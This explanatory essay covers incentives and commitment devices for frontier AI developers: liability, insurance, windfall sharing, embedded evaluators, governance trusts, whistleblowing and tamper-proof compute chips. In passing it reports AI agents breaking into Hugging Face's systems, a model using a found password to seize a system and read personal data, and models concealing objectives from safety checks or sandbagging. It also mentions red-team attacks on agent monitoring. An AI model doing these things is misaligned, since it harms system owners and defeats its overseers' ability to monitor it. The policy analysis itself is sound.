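Customers often can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, so an accident may hurt both. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm its business. Suppose an accident costs five companies a total of $50 billion in lost sales, spread evenly. The company that caused it loses only $10 billion, so its incentive to prevent the accident is a fifth of the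 industry's. The other four would pay for better precautions, but they can't adopt them on its behalf.

### Paying for harm

Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms, including those who never bought its products. In principle, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

This fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A company with $100 billion to lose would go bankrupt before paying in full, so its own expected cost is only 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion. If $2 billion of extra testing would halve the risk, society would save $5 billion in expected harm, but the company would save only $500 million. The company would therefore decline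 the testing, even though the benefit to society is more than twice the cost.

More generally, a company with assets A that might cause harm H will pay for a precaution only if the cost is less than A/H times the precaution's value to society. Here that fraction is a tenth. If victims have only an even chance of winning in court, it falls to a twentieth.

Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this idea, taken from the economist Steven Shavell, to start-ups that sell AI legal services. These companies have little money, so even modest harms can leave them judgment-proof.

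The largest developers have much more to lose. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and the stock market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its shareholders could therefore lose more than the $1 trillion in the example, which gives them a much stronger reason for caution. But most of that value comes from expected future profits, which would vanish after a catastrophe, so the victims couldn't collect it. Those profits also depend on keeping up with competitors, so shareholders have more to lose from falling behind as well.

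Victims may also find it hard to prove a developer is responsible. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that this isn't enough because fault is hard to trace in systems that nobody fully understands and that several companies may have helped build. It adds that lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines too small to matter, so executives should be personally liable as well. An executive has far less money than the company, so personal liability would deter mainly by threatening a career or, if the law allowed it, prison.

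Liability is a form of enforcement, because after harm occurs, a court has to find that a company broke a rule and then make it pay. Liability therefore can't replace enforcement where no court has power over the developer. Within one country, liability can still change what developers do if they expect to lose in court.

### A lawsuit and a prospectus

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is now testing this. On September 29, 2026, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and that people at the company either knew or deliberately avoided knowing. They blame OpenAI's decisions to turn off the agents' cyber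 safeguards and to give the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, but plaintiffs still have to prove their other claims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

LASST is asking for an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly causing such break-ins or using business practices that threaten the public with serious harm. Since the break-in did little damage, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company far more than compensation would. The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. An injunction can prevent further accidents, but these cases were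 brought only after an accident or an alleged harm.

Investors can also make a company think about risk, and American law requires a company to tell them what might go wrong before it sells them shares. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's filing of October 26 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's used 38 of more than 250. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives from some safety techniques. Anthropic also told investors more about the break-ins by its own models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that in one, a model used a password it had found to take control of a system, then changed settings and read someone's personal information.

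These disclosures are unusually frank, but their purpose is to protect shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus. A warning also makes it harder for shareholders to sue later by claiming that the company misled them, so it may protect Anthropic from its investors without making anyone safer.

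The filing also shows why shareholders might oppose a slowdown. Mills reports that Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments and that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company that paused for six months would still owe those minimum payments. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, and it will adopt embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei may sincerely want a slower pace, but he now has to explain its cost to people who bought shares in a fast-growing company.

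### What insurance could add

Insurance could solve the limited-assets problem by making a company pay for risk in advance. In the earlier example, an insurer covering the full $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion, the expected loss. The extra testing would cut the expected loss to $5 billion, so the company would spend $2 billion on testing to save $5 billion on its premium, which is what society would want.

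The company wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance, the risk costs it only $1 billion in expectation, so it has no reason to pay $10 billion to remove that risk. A government would have to require the insurance. The insurer would need $1 trillion to pay a claim and a way to tell whether the company had done the testing.

Insurers have little of the money or information they would need. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. That is 0.03 percent of the harm in the example. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that much larger losses would be almost uninsurable. Anthropic told investors that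 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Its own insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Many insurers are preparing to cover less AI-related damage. CSIS reports that by April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. Insurers don't have to use approved exclusions, and AIG had no current plans to use the one it sought. A few specialist insurers do cover AI, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

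The insurers are cautious partly because many customers could suffer losses at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a loss per year. If the losses are independent, an insurer expects about 10 claims a year and will almost never face more than 20. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and one fault would harm them all, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. It also has trouble setting a price because it can't see which models its customers use or how carefully they use them.

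Insurance exclusions discourage ordinary businesses from using AI, but they do little to discourage a developer from training a dangerous model, because training one requires no insurance. Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, so a business that paid $1 million in that period and lost $50 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $1 million. Copyright claims are an exception, since the large developers promise to cover them.

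OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the company it insures. A captive can have tax advantages, but unless it passes the risk on to other insurers, the developer still pays for any claims itself and no outsider has a reason to check the developer's conduct.

Insurance has nevertheless made other industries safer. In 1896, fire insurers founded the association that now writes many American fire codes, and car insurers have funded influential crash tests. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can do the most good where a product's failure would be catastrophic and would mainly hurt people other than its buyers, because the market punishes such failures least. He doubts that insurers will take on this role for frontier AI by default. He proposes a law requiring developers to insure against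 catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they would own together. The law would also forbid them to rely on captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover themselves. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and would benefit from more demand for it, though the company didn't fund the paper.

A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to inspect the others, since it would share the cost of their accidents. But it could pay only what its members had put in or could borrow. In 1957, the US government helped solve this problem for nuclear power by capping reactor operators' liability and backing their insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, recommends similar rules for AI. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe even if it had been careful, but only up to a fixed amount. Trout answers the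 objection that a cap could encourage carelessness by arguing that a company's liability already ends when its money runs out. That holds for a cap near the company's total wealth, but a much lower cap would encourage more carelessness.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance. Requiring it would be enforcement, so insurance can supplement the law but still depends on it.

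### A developer's own survival

Roman Yampolskiy has argued in interviews that the people building superintelligence should stop for their own sake, because they would die with everyone else. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people won't be able to keep a superintelligence under control, and he has put the chance that it will destroy humanity above 99 percent. Developers could act on this self-interest without caring about strangers, trusting a rival or fearing a regulator.

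This is a very good argument for anyone who shares Yampolskiy's estimate. If building a system means almost certain death, a developer should refuse to build it whatever its rivals do. Amodei agrees, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he believes safe AI is possible, and the theorems described earlier don't prove him wrong, because they rule out a method that works for every system, not safe control of a particular one.

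Many developers think the danger is serious but far from certain. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing, but they might board it if they thought they would otherwise be on a more dangerous one.

Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and a rival's has a 20 percent chance. If the rival will certainly build its system unless the developer builds first, going ahead lowers the developer's risk of death from 20 percent to 15. If the rival is only 50 percent likely to build, holding back lowers the risk from 15 percent to 10. The two choices are equally dangerous when the rival is 75 percent likely to build.

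The excuse that "someone else will build it" works only if the developer's system prevents the rival from building one. If both systems run, and their risks of 15 and 20 percent are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. By going ahead, the developer then raises its own risk of death from 20 percent to 32. Leading companies tend to attract competitors, as Amodei concedes, so the excuse is weaker than it sounds.

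Amodei's other reason for continuing is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This makes sense if whoever builds it can control it. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can, a dictator would gain nothing from building it, and no one would be safer if another country built it first. A government that wrongly believed it could control the system might still build it, but that is a reason to persuade or stop that government, not to build the system sooner.

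When developers disagree about the danger, one may go ahead even if most are cautious. Imagine ten developers who would all stop if they judged the danger correctly, but each has an independent 10 percent chance of badly underestimating it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. Better evidence about the risk would make such errors rarer, but the argument from survival can't restrain developers who remain unconvinced.

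The limited-assets problem also applies to survival, because a developer has only one life to lose. A mountaineer may reasonably accept a 1 percent chance of dying on a climb, but a developer who accepts the same chance on behalf of 8 billion people imposes 80 million expected deaths. Someone old or ill who hopes AI will find a cure may accept an even higher risk. Fear of death also gives developers no reason to prevent harms they expect to survive, such as an attack on another country's power grid.

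Developers don't know which model will be the first they can't control. Each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, so a developer who intends to stop in time can keep going until it is too late.

### Sharing the gains

A developer may also race because the winner could become enormously rich while the losers get nothing. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only transformative AI could produce them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, for example by supporting people who lose their jobs. The amount depends on a company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Profits are divided into ranges and, as with income tax, each range's rate applies only to the profits within it.

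| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this range that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a company that makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

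Such a promise costs little if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060, and they discount future payments by 10 percent a year. The expected cost is about $649 million in 2019, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At a 20 percent chance, the cost would be about $13 billion. An early promise is also easier to defend legally, because American courts generally let directors make donations that may benefit the company, and judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time.

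To see how sharing could slow a race, suppose two equally matched developers compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects 50. If one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, but it adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. It then expects 0.9 × 60, or 54, so it cuts corners.

Suppose the two developers have agreed that the winner will give the loser 30. Each still expects 50 if both are careful. A developer that cuts corners expects 0.9 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30), or 48.6, so it is better off being careful. Sharing narrows the gap between winning and losing, which reduces what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The promise has to be believable, because a developer that expects the winner to keep everything will race as before.

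The Windfall Clause would do this much less effectively because it gives the money to humanity as a whole, so the losing company's shareholders would still get almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues claim only that sharing across borders might reduce international competition. But $488 billion a year shared equally among 10 billion people is about $49 each. A country of 1.4 billion would receive $68 billion, which would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival with $5 trillion in profits and a military advantage.

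The clause's design also limits its effect on the race. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies that sign to stay competitive with those that don't, and to always have a reason to earn more. A donation large enough to make winning unattractive would defeat both aims. Rivals could share profits more directly by owning part of each other, but antitrust authorities might object because the companies would have less reason to compete on price.

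*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way alongside taxation and a means for companies to demonstrate their commitment to the common good. A government could tax the profits instead, but it would probably spend most of the money at home. A company can also sign the clause without waiting for legislation. Signing would be weak evidence of good intentions, though, because a reckless company can also promise money it may never owe. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company might avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting, or refuse to pay at all.

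OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It abolished the limit when it restructured in October 2025, after investors had valued the company at about $500 billion. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares, so it will still benefit if OpenAI wins, but the other shareholders' returns are no longer limited.

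## Commitments that can be inspected or cannot be withdrawn

Rivals have little reason to rely on a developer's promise if the developer can secretly break it or easily withdraw it. Suppose a company thinks its rival is as likely to secretly break a promise to hold back as to keep it. Hearing the promise shouldn't change that estimate, because a rival that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

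Suppose inspectors inside the rival would catch cheating 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they report nothing wrong, the chance that the rival is holding back rises from 50 percent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent. In the earlier game with a 15 percent risk of disaster, a developer had to be 77 percent sure of its rival before holding back, so this report would be enough. Inspectors who caught only half of all cheating would raise the estimate to 67 percent, which is too low.

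A penalty works by removing the reason to cheat. A developer can subject itself to inspections or penalties without a regulator, by inviting inspectors in or giving up some of its power to change course.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release. As Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, such tests come too late to catch an accident like the Hugging Face break-in. They also can't check the company's procedures, for example to see whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model.

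In September 2026, Amodei gave embedded evaluators three jobs: checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess models and their training processes. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

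*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of a Japanese news site, describes the terms under which a team of six people from METR has employee-like access inside Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The rest of METR is not allowed to see the team's work. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident.

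OpenAI's arrangements, which began in November, are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms for Apollo Research, which will look for signs that models are covertly working against their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
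| What they may publish | Their analysis, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports on agreed subjects |
| What the company may remove | Information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He thinks that Goodfire, another of the four organisations involved, is doing something close to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom and can set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

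Three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that a few outsiders with good access can find real faults. METR's *Updates* describes one in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and another in which employees of METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses. But the companies wanted to find and fix these weaknesses, and they may give much less help to an evaluator checking whether they have broken a promise.

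### Who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or, at present, from their employees. But it does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models for its research. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or a government should pay instead. Neither kind of funding exists yet. The current arrangement doesn't meet Anthropic's own definition of independence, which rules out evaluators that depend financially on the company they evaluate.

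METR's critics worry more about social ties than about money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety. These ties matter because readers often have to take METR's word, as they did when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of the company's automated research.

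Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the company's policies offer little protection against this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, but Anthropic has revised the policy many times since 2023 and can do so again. If a company dismissed its evaluators, the dismissal would at least be public, and rivals could treat it as a warning.

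AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes stronger protection. It calls for companies to accept limits on lawsuits against evaluators, for funding to continue after an unflattering report, and for evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board. These terms would make it harder for executives to suppress a finding, though the company would still have to agree to them.

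### What an evaluator can do about a breach

Amodei's comparison with banking is weakest on the power to intervene. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, says American bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, restrict its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. An embedded evaluator can investigate and report, but can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions.

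Hill is right about their formal powers, but a report can still hurt a company if other companies have promised to respond to it. Suppose OpenAI agreed to hold back for as long as METR found that Anthropic was doing so. If METR reported a breach, OpenAI could penalize Anthropic by ending its own restraint. The companies have no such agreement yet. For now, an adverse report can embarrass a company, and it may give California's attorney general evidence that the company departed from its published framework.

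The power to close a bank hasn't made supervision reliable either. Hill notes that examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. The law Amodei proposed in November would supply much of the missing authority, but it would replace a voluntary arrangement with enforcement.

### Giving power to trustees and foundations

A company can also change who controls it, so that its executives or investors can't easily abandon its mission. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are *public benefit corporations* under Delaware law. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter.

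This does more to protect directors who choose caution than to compel them to be cautious. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, and courts generally accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally turn the company back into an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024, and CNBC noticed only the following year.

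Anthropic's *Long-Term Benefit Trust* is a stronger device. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority of the board. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so either the trustees accepted that decision or they couldn't prevent it.

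The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. On safety, the operating company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt the release of a model. These conditions are harder to undo than a company policy because state officials hold OpenAI to them. The foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors, but when OpenAI restructured, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

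| Device | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| Public-benefit status | Usually a majority of the voting shares |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large supermajority of shareholders |
| Control by OpenAI's foundation | The foundation's directors, subject to the attorneys general |
| A company's own whistleblowing policy | The company |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Legislators |

Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 had less effect on control than its size suggests. The company sold 980 million shares in the base offering, about 5 percent of the total. Its value of $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price of about $97 implies roughly 18 billion shares. The new investors couldn't overturn the Trust by themselves, but that could change as early investors and employees sell their shares to funds that care less about Anthropic's mission.

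The listing also makes it easier to sue. Shareholders in an unlisted Delaware benefit corporation need 2 percent of its shares to sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose, a stake that would be worth $35 billion at Anthropic's first-day value. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A pension fund could now sue if it thought the directors were neglecting safety, but another shareholder could sue if it thought a long pause gave too little weight to profits. Neither would win easily, since courts tend to defer to directors.

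### Staff who report what they see

Employees can expose breaches that evaluators miss, if they can speak without losing too much money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it. AIWI, which campaigns for better protection of AI whistleblowers, credits OpenAI with publishing its whistleblowing policy after that year's scandals, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published only parts of theirs or none at all.

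A published policy tells employees whom to approach, but it can't protect them if the company ignores it. California's frontier AI law gives employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents a right they can enforce in court. It bans retaliation against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, including when they report to certain people inside the company. A danger is catastrophic under the law if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A METR evaluator working at Anthropic may not be protected, because METR is the employer.

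The law is also less helpful to someone who takes a concern to an outside research group. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they deny mishandling sensitive information and fear that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers had accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

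Outsiders can't settle who is right without the evidence, and OpenAI holds most of it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the case shows how far AI companies alone decide what the public learns about safety incidents. The case also matters for embedded evaluators, who learn a great deal from candid conversations. Employees who fear dismissal will be careful about what they say, even to someone the company has invited in.

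### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

Trustees can lose a vote, and evaluators report a breach only after it has begun. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could make some breaches physically impossible. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, adds a *guarantee processor* to an AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that enters or leaves the chip.

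Suppose a company promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The device would work roughly as follows:

1. The company installs the rule on the guarantee processors in its data centres for a fixed term, such as a year.
2. During training, the processors count operations and send one another signed totals, so that the company can't evade the limit by dividing the work among many chips.
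3. If a training run reaches the limit, the processors block it.
4. They produce a signed statement that the run stayed within the limit. Rivals can check the signature without learning the exact total or seeing the company's code.
5. If anyone tries to open an enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys inside, and the chip can no longer sign anything. The owners could also choose a version that destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

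If a company renews a fixed-term rule well before it expires, rivals will have warning before the rule lapses. For example, if the company renews a one-year term every month, the rule always has at least 11 months left. If the company misses a renewal, its rivals have those 11 months to ask why and to prepare to stop restraining themselves.

Such a warning changes the repeated game described earlier. A developer that raced without notice got 5 in the first round because its rival was still holding back. If it has to give notice, the rival can start racing at the same moment, so the developer gets only 1 in that round and every later one, compared with 3 per round for holding back. Even a very impatient developer then does better by holding back, as long as the rule covers all of its chips and the rival can respond before the term ends.

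The chips would also need regular software updates to fix security flaws. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might block its AI chip if the owner failed to install an update for, say, three months. A company that missed this deadline couldn't use its chips at all, whereas one that let its promise expire would be free to train whatever it liked.

Much of this existed only as a design when Petrie and colleagues published it in April 2025.

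| Part | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Encryption and some verification on a single AI chip | On sale |
| The same protection for jobs that use many chips | Nvidia had suggested its next generation would have it |
| Guarantee processor that can enforce changing rules | Designed |
| Enclosure that can resist a determined government | Designed, with technical problems still to solve |
| International control of the rules | Proposed |

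Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and handle only simple rules. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built a simpler feature, optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. The software could help expose smuggling, but it doesn't limit what the owner does with the chip.

### Tampering and misuse

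The owner of the chips has the motive and the opportunity to break them open. If defeating one enclosure costs $50,000, freeing 10,000 chips would cost $500 million, which might deter a company but not a government that expected a decisive advantage. A flaw in the design could be much worse, because an attacker might use it to free every chip at once. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to public inspection so that experts on all sides can look for flaws. They also want all parties to monitor the factories in case one party tries to hide a back door.

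Someone could also cheat by training on older chips that don't have the enclosures. And a guarantee processor can confirm a model's score on a test, but it can't detect whether someone trained the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call detecting this a very difficult open problem.

If the device works, whoever controls the rules could shut down another country's data centres by withholding updates. A thief who stole the keys for signing updates could shut them down too. Fear of such control is already affecting the chip trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any and argued publicly that chips should never contain a "kill switch".

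Petrie and colleagues would let the parties decide who may change the rules, from the owner alone to a quorum of several states. Each choice has a drawback. For example, if four states must all agree, any one of them can block the repair of a bad rule, but if three are enough, they can impose a rule on the fourth. One partial remedy that Petrie and colleagues list is a set of permitted uses that no later update could forbid, which might keep hospitals and weather services running during a dispute.

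### Binding oneself to the wrong rule

A promise that nobody can withdraw may lock in a bad rule, because people are still learning what makes AI safe. A fixed limit on computing would weaken as developers learned to train equally capable models with less of it, even if nobody broke the limit. A rule requiring every model to pass a particular safety test might do harm, because developers would train their models to pass it and could teach them to hide their faults.

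A rule could also stop a developer from responding to an emergency. If a reckless rival released a dangerous system, the developer might need a stronger model to defend against it but be unable to train one because its own chips enforce the rule. Suppose a rule has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming harmful. Over a five-year term, the chance that it becomes harmful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and the developer might then be bound by it for years. With a one-year term, the developer could decline to renew and would be bound for at most 12 more months. The term needs to be long enough for rivals to respond to a lapse, but extending it beyond that adds risk without making the promise much more convincing.

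An irrevocable threat is more dangerous than an irrevocable promise of restraint. Suppose two states each want the other to back down, and each sees that it would gain by committing first. Both might rush to program an automatic response, such as sabotaging the other's data centres if it crosses some line, before thinking carefully about where the line should be. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger. If both succeed, neither can stop its response when a false alarm sets it off. A chip that limits only its owner's training avoids this danger, because the worst it can do by mistake is stop work that should have continued.
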